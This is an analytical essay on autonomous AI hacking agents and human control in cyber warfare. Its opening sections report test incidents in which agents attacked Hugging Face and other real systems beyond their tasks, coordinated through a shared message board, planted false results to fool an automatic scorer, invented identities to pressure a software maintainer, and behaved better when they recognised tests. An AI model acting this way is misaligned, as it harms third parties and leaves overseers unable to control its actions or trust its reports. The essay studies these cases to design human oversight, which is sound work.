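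The agents discovered they could leave each other messages on a shared server that supplied them with software. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

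Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's live dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They went from a single machine to administrative access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

No person chose Hugging Face as a target or approved any step of the attack. The agents organised the work themselves. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Others announced risky plans in advance so that their peers could object, although one allowed only about 40 seconds. After an agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

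OpenAI's staff had earlier chances to intervene. On 27 June they traced suspicious network traffic to another run of the same test and found agents using the server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded and disabled the server. OpenAI replaced it and resumed testing on 7 July. It did not connect its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack.

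METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Within four hours, agents stuck on such tasks found a general way to produce the right answers. But they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have got full marks without attacking anyone.

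The agents also recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they expected the results to be useful to the other agents, and because they tended to help their "peers". More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly took part. At least one refused, describing the activity as malicious.

OpenAI notes that the test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among those 198. Agents were more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. OpenAI also points to training. The research model had sometimes earned rewards for cheating or for breaking out of the tools it was supposed to use, and it did both more often as training went on. OpenAI adds that its commercial products are much safer. In preliminary experiments, giving agents the software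 and instructions that customers get reduced their tendency to break into other systems by more than 99%.

The two explanations are compatible, but METR could check only part of OpenAI's. Its agreement with the company excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour. METR took no payment, and OpenAI's redactions removed little that mattered to METR's conclusions. But METR's team had only six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read records too long for people to review.

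At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 agent records contained false results that agents had planted. All the cases METR found were small experiments. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the false results seldom seemed meant to deceive people, as opposed to the automatic scorer. Even so, a commander who planned to supervise agents by reading their logs would have reason to worry.

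### Other tests that reached real systems

Anthropic had similar accidents on a smaller scale. In July 2026 it announced that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and had found three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. According to TechSpot, the incidents took place over six runs and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. That is about one run in 23,500, so a break-in is unlikely in any single run, but a company that does this many can expect some. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by 9 September.

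In the first three cases, the agent's task was to break into another machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the agent it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. People set the goal and gave the agent false information about its surroundings, and the agent chose which real systems to enter.

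In its September assessment, Anthropic nevertheless judged the models' behaviour to be misaligned, meaning not what their developers intended. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal what they did. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes the company as saying that a model recognised its target was real and stopped unprompted in only one of the first three cases. An analyst quoted in the same article objected that it is unclear whether models are really escaping on their own. The objection has some force, because a soldier who is mistakenly given live ammunition during an exercise is not the only one to blame. But most of the models did not stop, as a soldier should when he sees that the bullets are real.

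The British case is harder to blame on a misunderstanding, because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out. AISI's *Incident Report* says that its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026, during a routine test with some safety filters off. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and knew of no real-world harm, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. In the most serious of these, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer to accept the code, according to Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026).

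AISI's first explanation was partly that it had set up the tasks incorrectly. They had no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. Cyber Daily reports that the testers had also thought it unnecessary to forbid social engineering (manipulating people to get access).

AISI replayed the scenario in a follow-up published in October. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce how often it attacked. When AISI separately asked the model about such an attack, it often answered that the attack would be harmful. This is strong evidence against the idea that agents overstep only because they treat everything as a simulation. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. Their lower attack rate may therefore reflect improved behaviour, or only a greater ability to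 recognise tests.

Impossible tasks contributed to both the OpenAI and the AISI incidents, and an armed force could easily assign such tasks too. A commander might order an agent to cut the power to a radar through a network that offers no way to do it. An agent trained to keep trying might try to do it through other systems the commander never meant to touch.

### Criminals and other attackers

None of these tests involved anyone who wanted to do harm. When attackers have used AI, outsiders usually know much less about what people decided. In June 2025, Anthropic identified a case in which a hacker used Claude for intrusions but people directed the work throughout. Anthropic contrasts this case with the espionage campaign three months later.

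On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attackers' use of AI since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

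These warnings are good evidence that attackers use AI but weak evidence that the AI acts autonomously. "AI-enabled" can describe an agent that works alone for hours or a person who asks a chatbot to improve an email. The campaigns against infrastructure could also be crime, espionage or preparation for sabotage. A case in Taiwan seems to have involved more automation. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) mentions that researchers at the security company Dream found an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents.

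Attackers' access to capable agents depends largely on open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run the models on their own computers. Developers cannot monitor these copies or switch them off. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. In July, AISI had estimated from its own tests that the best open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

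Open models are also cheaper to run. A long attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Later in October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. That result is more worrying for defenders than GLM-5.3's score of 84.5% on CyberGym, which was higher than those of two leading American models. Epoch AI suspects that this benchmark is essentially at its ceiling, so small differences near the top mean little.

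If a lag of six to seven months also applied to Mythos Preview, anyone could run a comparable model by about November 2026. It may take longer, because Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend. AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match such a jump. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a June warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as accepting that governments can no longer keep these capabilities from malicious users.

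### Armed conflict

There appears to be no public record of a language-model agent causing damage in an armed conflict. The nearest known case is from Ukraine, where the national computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described a program called LAMEHUG in July 2025. The program used a language model to write the commands for collecting documents from infected computers. CERT-UA linked it, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. Its developers wrote the prompts in advance, so it had much less freedom than the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It stole files but did not disrupt anything.

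NotPetya, a worm with fixed rules, therefore remains a better example of autonomous damage during a war than anything a language model is known to have done. But the lack of damage in the recent cases probably has more to do with the agents' goals than with their abilities. OpenAI's agents gained administrative access at Hugging Face, which would normally let an intruder delete data or shut machines down, but they were looking for information about a test. They had already disabled OpenAI's own server by accident.

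Secrecy may also hide military cases. Researchers could analyze Stuxnet because it left copies of itself on thousands of computers. An agent that sends its commands from a rented server leaves much less behind, and a victim may be unable to tell whether a person or a model chose each step. The Pentagon's 2026 instruction on testing cyber tools covers attack code whose decision logic uses AI, which suggests the American armed forces either have such tools or expect to have them.

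## What human control would mean for autonomous cyber operations

A government that uses an autonomous cyber capability has to decide which parts of the operation a person must control, whether or not the capability counts as a weapon. Most proposals for human control were designed for guns and drones. Some of their measures work on a computer network almost unchanged, some need a substitute, and others fail.

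### What human control requires

The campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Article 36 (2016) started from two premises in a background paper for that year's Geneva meeting. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, does not control the weapon in any real sense.

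The group proposed four elements of control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and clear enough for its users to understand. Users need accurate information about what they want to achieve, how the weapon works and where they are using it. A person has to make the decision while that information is still accurate, and may need a way to intervene later. Finally, the commander must be accountable, and so should the people who produce and maintain the system.

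Article 36 also argued that the law requires a person to make a legal judgment about each attack, because the rule on precautions addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and those are people. One attack may include several strikes on several objects, but it needs some limit in time and space. Otherwise a commander could call a month of fighting a single attack and make only one judgment, at the start. The group feared that autonomous weapons would stretch the concept of an attack in this way. The same danger exists with a language-model agent, which may take thousands of steps after a single order.

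*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint SIPRI and ICRC report (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), recommends a more practical combination of limits on the weapon, control of its surroundings, and supervision by a person who can step in. The limits on the weapon cover its targets, its effects, and where and how long it operates. The report concludes that a user legally needs "reasonable certainty" about a weapon's effects and the ability to limit them. Control of the surroundings is the hardest of the three measures to achieve in a cyber operation. A navy can warn civilian ships away from an area, but asking a power company's customers to disconnect would give the operation away.

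In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two more general conditions for human control. The first, "tracking", requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. The second, "tracing", requires its actions to be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for it. Neither condition requires anyone to watch the system all the time, and a system with a person at the controls can still fail both.

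Worms and agents have opposite weaknesses under this account. NotPetya could not treat a ministry differently from a shipping company, but its makers knew exactly what rules they had written. An agent can recognise a hospital and stop, but it may also carry on, as OpenAI's agents did when they kept attacking Hugging Face after noting that the attack was unethical. It is also hard to find anyone who understands an agent well enough to satisfy the second condition, since even its developers cannot list what it will do.

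*Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (Ekelhof, 2018) points out that discussions of human control usually look only at the operator and the weapon while it is in use. This focus would miss most of the human control over Stuxnet, because its developers made nearly all the important decisions before releasing it.

### The retreat from "meaningful"

Article 36 preferred "meaningful" to "appropriate" because "meaningful" is a general standard that does not vary with context. But the group thought every such adjective was vague until states defined the elements of control, and it did not want the choice of word to delay that work.

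The United States has used the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", rather than "control", in its own directive since 2012. The chair of the Geneva talks put "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the title of a 2025 background paper, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The chair's phrase looks like a compromise between the American standard and the campaigners' demand for control.

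The wording changed again in the last week of talks in 2026. The draft then required "human judgment and control", with a separate paragraph on context, and the chair proposed reversing this to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because it thought the old order encouraged people to read the text as requiring ongoing control over a system while it operates. The United Kingdom and Japan also supported the change, but Norway was sceptical and regarded the old phrase as "already a major concession", according to the United Nations transcript. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" before it could suggest that a machine might control itself. Human Rights Watch also asked states to attach "human" to both words in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

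According to the United Nations transcript, the chair kept the new order when presenting the adopted report a week later, referring to a requirement of control and human judgment, and Russia said that states should decide for themselves what form control takes. Türkiye had already stated on the record its understanding that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. UNODA listed a side event with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. The ICRC still uses the older term, including in the headline of *Autonomous weapons* (2026), its statement to the Review Conference on 18 November.

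Giving up constant direct control matters less for cyber operations than campaigners might fear. The ICRC told delegates that the law does not necessarily require direct control over a weapon, but does require people to control its effects in a particular attack. That standard suits software, which runs too fast for anyone to steer command by command. Pakistan's objection is more serious. A developer could set a second AI model to watch the first and block its worst actions, and call this "control". That might be a useful safeguard, but it would involve no human judgment.

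### The UN measures applied to software

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS lists five measures through which states should ensure human judgement and control. The July 2026 draft had four, and the chair edited them further in September. The ICRC considered all the measures a necessary minimum, while Israel and Canada saw them as options that depend on the circumstances. They were written for physical weapons, but each has some equivalent for software.

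Limits on types of target carry over well to cyber operations, because software can check what it has reached before it acts, as Stuxnet did. But an agent's access often lets it do far more to a target than whoever gave the order intended, so the order needs to list permitted actions as well as targets.

The December draft also restricted autonomous weapons to "military objects", and the ICRC wants to narrow this to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC's limit would be severe for software, because an air-defence computer is military by nature but a power company or a commercial data centre is not, however much the army depends on it. A state that accepted the rule could still attack a utility that had become a lawful target, but a person would have to direct the operation.

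**Duration.** Programmers can give software an expiry date more easily than engineers can give one to a mine. Stuxnet, for example, stopped spreading after a set date. But the effects may outlast the program. NotPetya needed about an hour on a machine, and its victims spent weeks rebuilding their networks. An order therefore needs separate time limits for the software and the disruption, and the second is possible only if someone can undo the disruption. Article 36 adds that a commander's information goes out of date. While a program waits in a network for eight months, a clinic may move into the building it was meant to cut off, so someone should check the target again before the program acts.

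Limiting the geographic area of an operation mostly fails for cyber operations. Article 36 reasons that a larger area makes a weapon less predictable, although a large area of sea may be easier to understand than a small area of land. On a network, distance indicates very little about risk. Two servers in the same rack may belong to a ministry and a hospital, and one army's network may span a continent. The obvious substitute is a list of permitted networks, identified by owner and checked against more than one feature, because addresses are reassigned.

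But the attacker seldom has a complete map at the start. The agent in the radar example reaches the utility's switches only after it discovers an engineer's laptop connected to both networks. A usable list would let the agent read within the listed networks and require human approval before it enters any other. This would slow the intrusion only at the few points where the agent crosses from one owner or system to another.

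The December draft listed a **defined perimeter** separately from geographic scope, but for software the list of networks has to serve both purposes. That list controls where the agent goes, not where it causes damage. An agent that never leaves the utility's network can still black out a hospital. The perimeter therefore has to include whatever depends on the target, such as the customers on an electrical line, which the attacker may have to estimate from incomplete records.

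The chair removed the limit on the number of engagements in September because the draft already restricted the "scale" of an operation. Denmark welcomed the deletion. Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC wanted the limit back, and Norway said it was a practical way to make a weapon return for fresh authorisation. For a cyber agent, the limit works only if "engagement" means an effect. If every machine the agent breaks into counts as an engagement, a limit of five would stop most intrusions before they reached their target.

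A worm also needs a limit on copying. Stuxnet had a partial one, since a copy on a USB drive was normally set to delete itself after infecting three computers. It still spread widely, because it also used local networks and each newly infected computer could infect more drives. Limiting how many computers each copy can infect therefore does not limit the total. It is safer to let the program copy itself only within listed networks, or not at all. For agents, the equivalent is a limit on how many other agents one agent may start or recruit.

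**No change of mission parameters by the system.** A worm with fixed rules satisfies this automatically, while an agent is the hardest case. The December draft mentions changes through "real-time machine learning", but a language model's weights usually stay the same while an agent runs, and its plan changes instead. If the first circuit breaker fails and the agent switches to shutting down the whole substation, the operation has changed even though the agent's instructions have not.

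According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye understood the final text to allow autonomous functions within parameters that a person has already authorised. An agent's freedom would then depend on how narrowly the person writes those parameters. An order to "cut power to the radar" would let it attack the substation, while an order to "open breaker 14" would not. Israel wanted to prohibit only changes to the parameters that would violate IHL. This would be a bad rule for an agent, because the agent would have to decide during an operation whether its new plan was lawful, a judgment the law gives to people.

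Written limits are also not enough, because in the test incidents of 2026 agents went beyond the tasks and systems their developers had intended. A separate program that the agent cannot alter should therefore enforce the list of networks, the permitted commands and the expiry date. For example, the operator's server can refuse to pass on commands to any address that is not on the list. This stops working once the agent has installed a program on the victim's machine that can send commands without going through the server. The agent might also break through the server's restrictions, since its main skill is getting past security controls.

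**Timely deactivation.** An operator can stop a remotely run agent by cutting off the model or server it uses, but this does not remove the hidden accounts and programs the agent has left behind. A worm without a connection cannot receive an order to stop, so it needs to shut itself down after a fixed time or when it loses contact. China noted that some small drones already deactivate when disconnected. Intruders will dislike shutdown on lost contact because it requires regular contact, which makes a program easier to detect and lets a defender disable it by blocking that contact.

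Stopping an agent partway through an operation can also do harm. If an operator halts the agent at 02:20, after it has opened the breaker but before it has closed it again, 3,000 homes stay without power until the utility's engineers find the fault. Deactivation in a cyber operation therefore has to include restoring the system if possible. Finland observed that every weapon has a point of no return after which nobody can call off the attack. That point comes within seconds when an agent wipes a disk that has no backup, though it may never come when the agent opens a breaker.

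**A responsible chain of command.** This measure is the easiest to adapt to cyber operations because it applies to people. The December draft calls for a human assessment of the legal obligations, particularly of the effects of selecting and engaging targets, and a named officer can make that assessment for a program as well as for a drone. Stop Killer Robots (2026) said in March that chains of command must always be human. This requirement needs stating now that agents assign work to other agents, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. If a commander gives an order to one agent, which then directs fifty more, the commander is the only person in the chain of command.

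### A better order for the radar operation

In the radar example, the commander told the agent to cut the radar's power from 02:00 to 02:40 and left the rest to it. The table shows how she could apply the measures instead.

| Measure | What the new order requires | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target and action | Open one breaker that a person has approved; give no other switching command | The utility's records may point to the wrong breaker |
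| Duration | Close the breaker by 02:40; end all activity by 03:00 | The breaker may not close on command |
| Networks | Read within the office network; ask before entering the control network | The laptop may join the two networks in a way that the filter misses |
| Number of engagements | One | One engagement still affects 3,000 homes and a clinic |
| Mission parameters | If the breaker does not respond, stop and report | The agent may treat a second breaker as part of the same task |
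| Deactivation | If contact is lost, close the breaker and stop | The agent may have lost its access to the breaker too |
| Chain of command | A named commander approves the breaker and the expected civilian harm | She may depend on the agent's own account of both |

At half past one, the agent reports that it has reached the control network and proposes a breaker to open. The commander now has a decision that the first order did not give her. She can see that the line also serves a pumping station and a clinic, and she can ask whether the clinic has a generator. She can decide that forty minutes without power is acceptable, or that her aircraft should take another route. She cannot be certain, but the law requires only a reasonable judgment on the information available.

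The new order also exposes a problem that arises if the radar's own generator starts. There is then no military reason to keep the power off, so the attacker has a duty to suspend the attack. Norway argued similarly in Geneva that approving a weapon before activation is not always enough, because the law requires people to reassess as circumstances change. An aircraft or a listening station could detect that the radar was still transmitting, and the commander could order the agent to close the breaker at once. The original order would not have made the agent do so before 02:40.

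These limits make the operation less likely to succeed. If the breaker fails, the agent stops and the aircraft must turn back or wait. A commander who finds that unacceptable can approve an alternative in advance, such as a second breaker with its own estimate of civilian harm. She can also rule out the substation beforehand because it supplies a hospital.

### How much one person can approve

Having a person approve everything the agent does would be impractical. Suppose an operation involves 1,000 consequential actions an hour, such as entering a machine, changing a setting or creating an account, and each takes two minutes to review. Every hour of the operation would then require 2,000 minutes of review, or about 33 people working without a break. Covering a whole day in eight-hour shifts would take about 100 people. Cutting each review to fifteen seconds would reduce the number needed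 at any one time to about four, but nobody can judge what a command will do to an unfamiliar network that quickly.

Approval therefore has to apply to stages or categories of action. In the radar operation, a person could approve entry to the control network, then the choice of breaker, and finally the command to open it. If each decision took twenty minutes, the operation would need one hour of one officer's time. Under approval by category, the agent might be free to read and map within the listed networks but need approval before deleting anything or sending a command to industrial equipment.

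The most natural dividing line is between intrusion and effects. Requiring a person's approval before any effect, but not before each step of the intrusion, fits Article 36's idea that people should exercise judgment over each individual attack. It would also preserve most of an agent's speed, since nearly all of its steps are part of the intrusion.

An intrusion is not always separate from an effect. A routine network scan can crash an old industrial controller, so an intrusion may cause an effect that nobody intended. Intruders also have to change the systems they enter to keep their access. If the agent decides which of its own actions count as effects, it can misclassify one and carry it out without approval, and nobody may notice. Separate software should classify the agent's commands, and a person should review any that it cannot classify. On equipment that controls power, water or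 medical devices, it would be sensible to require approval even for scanning.

The person giving approval also needs information from a source other than the agent, because the agent's reports may be as unreliable as Claude's were in the espionage campaign. An officer who approves the choice of a breaker based only on the agent's report is close to the person Article 36 described, who presses a button because a computer suggested it. A colleague could check the choice against the utility's published maps, or a second tool could read the load on the line. These checks take time, but at most a few decisions in each operation would need them.

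### The argument from speed

The main practical objection to human approval is that cyber conflict moves too fast for it. In September 2026, Singapore's delegate made a similar argument about air defence, saying that a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully when a missile arrives within seconds. The same reasoning applies to a network under attack, where a defender who waits for permission may lose to an attacker who does not. A worm can infect thousands of machines while an analyst is still reading the first alert, and an AI agent can change its approach each time the defenders block it.

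This argument is right for most defence, but it does not conflict with human control. A defensive program usually works on its owner's network, where it disconnects an infected computer or blocks an address. The owner has agreed to this and bears most of the consequences. A person can approve these responses in advance, as a ship's captain decides when to switch the Phalanx to automatic. Limits are still worth setting, since a hospital would not want security software to disconnect a ventilator for behaving oddly.

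The case for letting software act without human approval is much weaker when the defender strikes back at someone else's computer. Attackers commonly work through machines they have taken over, so the apparent source may belong to a school or a hospital in a third country. Finding out who owns it takes longer than blocking the traffic, and blocking it usually stops the immediate damage. A government could therefore let its software act alone within its own networks and require a person's approval for anything beyond them. In rare cases, the defender could stop an attack only at its source. A government that expected such attacks could approve narrow responses beforehand.

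The need for speed is a weak reason to skip human review in offensive operations, because the attacker chooses when to begin. People usually spend weeks or longer studying the target, gaining access and preparing the tools. Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of one plant's machinery before they could write the code that checked for it. A commander can review the target during that time, and delaying the effect by a few more minutes seldom matters.

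AI agents can shorten this preparation to hours, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. If that becomes normal, officers will no longer have weeks to consider a target. But a few hours are enough to answer one well-prepared question, and the agent saves time mostly on steps that nobody proposes to review. Decisions are harder during the operation, for example when a breaker fails while aircraft are on their way. Planners can prepare for the likely failures and approve a response to each. If anything else goes wrong, the agent should stop. The attacker may lose the mission, but stopping does not leave its own side undefended.

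Norway told Singapore that if the law requires a judgment at some point, people must be able to apply the result to the system at that point. It did not read the draft as requiring a person to intervene at every moment. A cyber operation has only a few points that require a legal judgment, and the attacker can usually decide in advance when they will come.

### Killing, and damage to data or services

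Much of the moral case for human control concerns killing. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that requiring human control would protect the dignity of human life, and that any decision to use force calls for great care and respect for the value of life. Many people feel it is wrong for a machine to select and kill a person, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. That feeling does not extend to an agent that deletes a ministry's payroll records, because the deletion may do serious harm but its target is not a person whose dignity could be violated.

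Other arguments for control do not depend on killing. The legal duties that Article 36 relies on also protect civilian objects, so someone has to judge the expected harm to a water system as well as to people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account is about responsibility, and they meant it to apply to civilian technology such as self-driving cars. If software shuts down a port for a month, the people who lose their jobs can reasonably ask who decided on it, and a person should have made that decision rather than leaving a program to find the port by itself.

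The importance of these arguments also depends on an operation's indirect effects on people. The agent that cuts the radar's power does not target patients in the clinic, but a patient may die if the backup power fails. Damage to data can also kill, for example if someone alters the blood types in a hospital's records. The dignity argument applies only weakly in these cases because the machine has not selected anyone to kill. The argument from care for human life applies fully because a person should have considered the danger before accepting it.

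The moral case for requiring human control is weak when an operation only copies files. Spying can wrong people and start diplomatic crises, so a government may have good reasons to supervise its autonomous agents closely. But the same reasons already apply to human spies, and they have little to do with the debate about lethal autonomous weapons. It would be hard to defend a rule that required the same control for stealing an email as for disabling a hospital, and even harder to get anyone to follow it.

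The amount of human control should therefore rise with the danger to people and with how hard the damage is to undo. Requiring a named commander's approval is easy to justify for an operation that cuts power or wipes a hospital's records, but a list of permitted networks may be enough for one that reads an enemy's mail. This requirement is weaker than the campaigners' demand in some cases, but it does not depend on the word "lethal". Human Rights Watch reports that states cut the reference to ethical considerations from the final text of September 2026, so the agreed requirement for drones now also rests on the law of armed conflict. A cyber operation that counts as an "attack" under that law needs the same human judgment, whether or not anyone is likely to die.

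## Whether a general-purpose AI model can be regulated as a weapon

An armed force that wants a hacking agent will probably build it on a general-purpose model, which its developer made for many tasks and sells mostly to people who write reports and software. A common argument is that weapon rules cannot cover such an agent, because states identify a weapon by its design or intended use. Developers design a general-purpose model for neither attack nor defence, and its ability to find software flaws is equally useful for repairing and exploiting them. On this view, the model is not a weapon, and giving it a task does not make it one.

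### Design, intention and use

Most official definitions of a weapon refer to design or intention. *Classification of Cyber Capabilities and Operations as Weapons, Means, or Methods* (Biller and Schmitt, 2019) collects several from military manuals. The US Air Force defines a weapon as a device "designed to kill, injure, disable or temporarily incapacitate people", or to have similar effects on property. Australia's definition includes intangible devices, so code can qualify if it was designed or intended to cause injury or damage in war.

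But the intention can be the user's rather than the manufacturer's. An army that acquires a general-purpose model to attack power stations intends that use, whatever the developer intended. Under some definitions, use alone is enough. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential but non-binding expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, treats software "used, designed, or intended to be used" for a cyber attack as a means of warfare. Austria took nearly the same position in 2024, according to CCDCOE's *Means and methods of cyber warfare*, a page from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. Read literally, "used" is too broad, because it would make an ordinary laptop a means of warfare while an attacker was using it for a cyber attack.

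Biller and Schmitt avoid this by excluding equipment that was not built specifically for hostile operations, which would exclude a commercial model. Their main argument goes further and excludes all code. They argue that a weapon must cause the harm directly, whereas code only gives instructions that the target system carries out. They compare code to a message from an air traffic controller telling a pilot that the plane is higher than it is. The controller is responsible for the crash, but nobody would call the message a weapon.

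If they are right, Stuxnet was not a weapon either, and it makes no difference whether a model is general-purpose. The legal scholar David Fidler objects that biological weapons also do much of their harm indirectly, through the body's reaction and the disruption of society, and that the nature and scale of such effects should count for cyber capabilities too. The comparison with the pilot is also weak, because a pilot can doubt an air traffic controller, while an industrial controller normally carries out any valid command, and the attacker relies on that. Boothby (2013), in *Methods and Means of Cyber Warfare*, considers the injurious or damaging effect the critical factor for every weapon, which seems a better basis for rules meant to limit harm. Governments have not settled the matter. According to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, most published state positions support classifying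 cyber capabilities case by case.

### What developers build and what users add

Developers build these models for many purposes, but an armed force may receive a different version from the public. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security users. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the commercial service has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, while Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. These differences do not make Claude Gov a weapon, since agencies also use it for analysis and planning. But a cyber unit that adds intrusion tools, stolen passwords and an order to cut the power has designed a system for attack, even though it did not design the model.

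The claim that attack and defence need the same skill is strongest for finding flaws. Someone who discovers that a program mishandles an overlong message has learned the same thing whether she works for the vendor or a spy agency, and defenders often write a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. A defender then writes a repair and checks that it breaks nothing else, while an attacker has to enter a particular network, stay hidden and reach the target machine. Companies hire testers to imitate such attacks, so even an agent built to hide may have a legitimate use.

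Governments already regulate other things that have both civilian and military uses, such as explosives, which quarries and armies both use. The argument from overlapping uses therefore shows only that a model with no task is not a weapon, which hardly anyone needs to dispute. An agent that an armed force has equipped and instructed to attack could still be one.

### The model, the agent or the operation

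Suppose the power company in the radar example rents a model to look for flaws in its own network, and the enemy's cyber unit rents the same model to break in. If the model itself counts as a weapon, then the power company and every student with a subscription also have a weapon. A workable rule would have to be based on the model together with its tools, access and instructions.

Under the test in Buchan's (2026) *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, a component belongs to a weapon system if it is an "integral element" of the weapon. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, would consider a targeting sensor when reviewing the missile system that contains it. Buchan regards Israel's Iron Dome air defence as one weapon system because an unbroken chain leads from identifying a rocket to intercepting it. The cyber unit's agent has a similar chain, from the order to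 the opening of the breaker, and the model makes the choices along the way. By this test, the model could be part of a weapon system when the cyber unit uses it but not when the power company does.

Iron Dome's chain ends in a missile, but the agent's ends in a routine command, so the combination that the UN text describes may still lack a weapon. Governments that want the definition to include such agents could add that software, access and instructions prepared together for an attack can count as a weapon.

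A general-purpose AI model can require legal review even if it is not a weapon. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". Buchan counts any equipment that directly affects a force's offensive capability as a means of warfare, including Lavender, an Israeli system that suggests people as targets to human analysts. By that standard, even a model that only finds flaws for human hackers to attack would need a review. Biller and Schmitt accept that some cyber operations are methods of warfare, so their view also allows for review. Whether a model counts as a weapon matters more in the United States, which is not a party to the protocol and, as a matter of policy, reviews only weapons and weapon systems.

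It is harder to decide how often to repeat the review. Buchan would require a new one after any material change, for example if software that defends a state's own network were modified to pursue attackers into theirs. A few lines of new instructions could make that change in an agent. Replacing the underlying model would also seem material, since the new one may behave differently, and developers release new models every few months. Although more than 170 states are parties to the protocol, Buchan cites a count of fewer than 20 countries known to carry out legal reviews.

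An operation may also involve no stable object that could be reviewed as a weapon. According to Just Security, weapons may become parts of a larger mesh of connected systems, so that the autonomy no longer lies mainly in the weapon. If fifty agents running on three companies' models carry out an attack together, identifying who ordered it is easier than identifying which software was the weapon. This favours rules about conduct, although such rules do little to control who obtains the software.

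### Export controls on intrusion software

Governments have tried to control hacking tools without first deciding whether they were weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In December 2013 its members added "intrusion software" to the dual-use list, mainly because companies were selling spyware to repressive governments.

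The members defined intrusion software as software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and that either extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside. They put export controls on the systems for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with this software, and on the technology for developing it. They exempted the software itself so that a traveller with an infected laptop would not count as an arms exporter.

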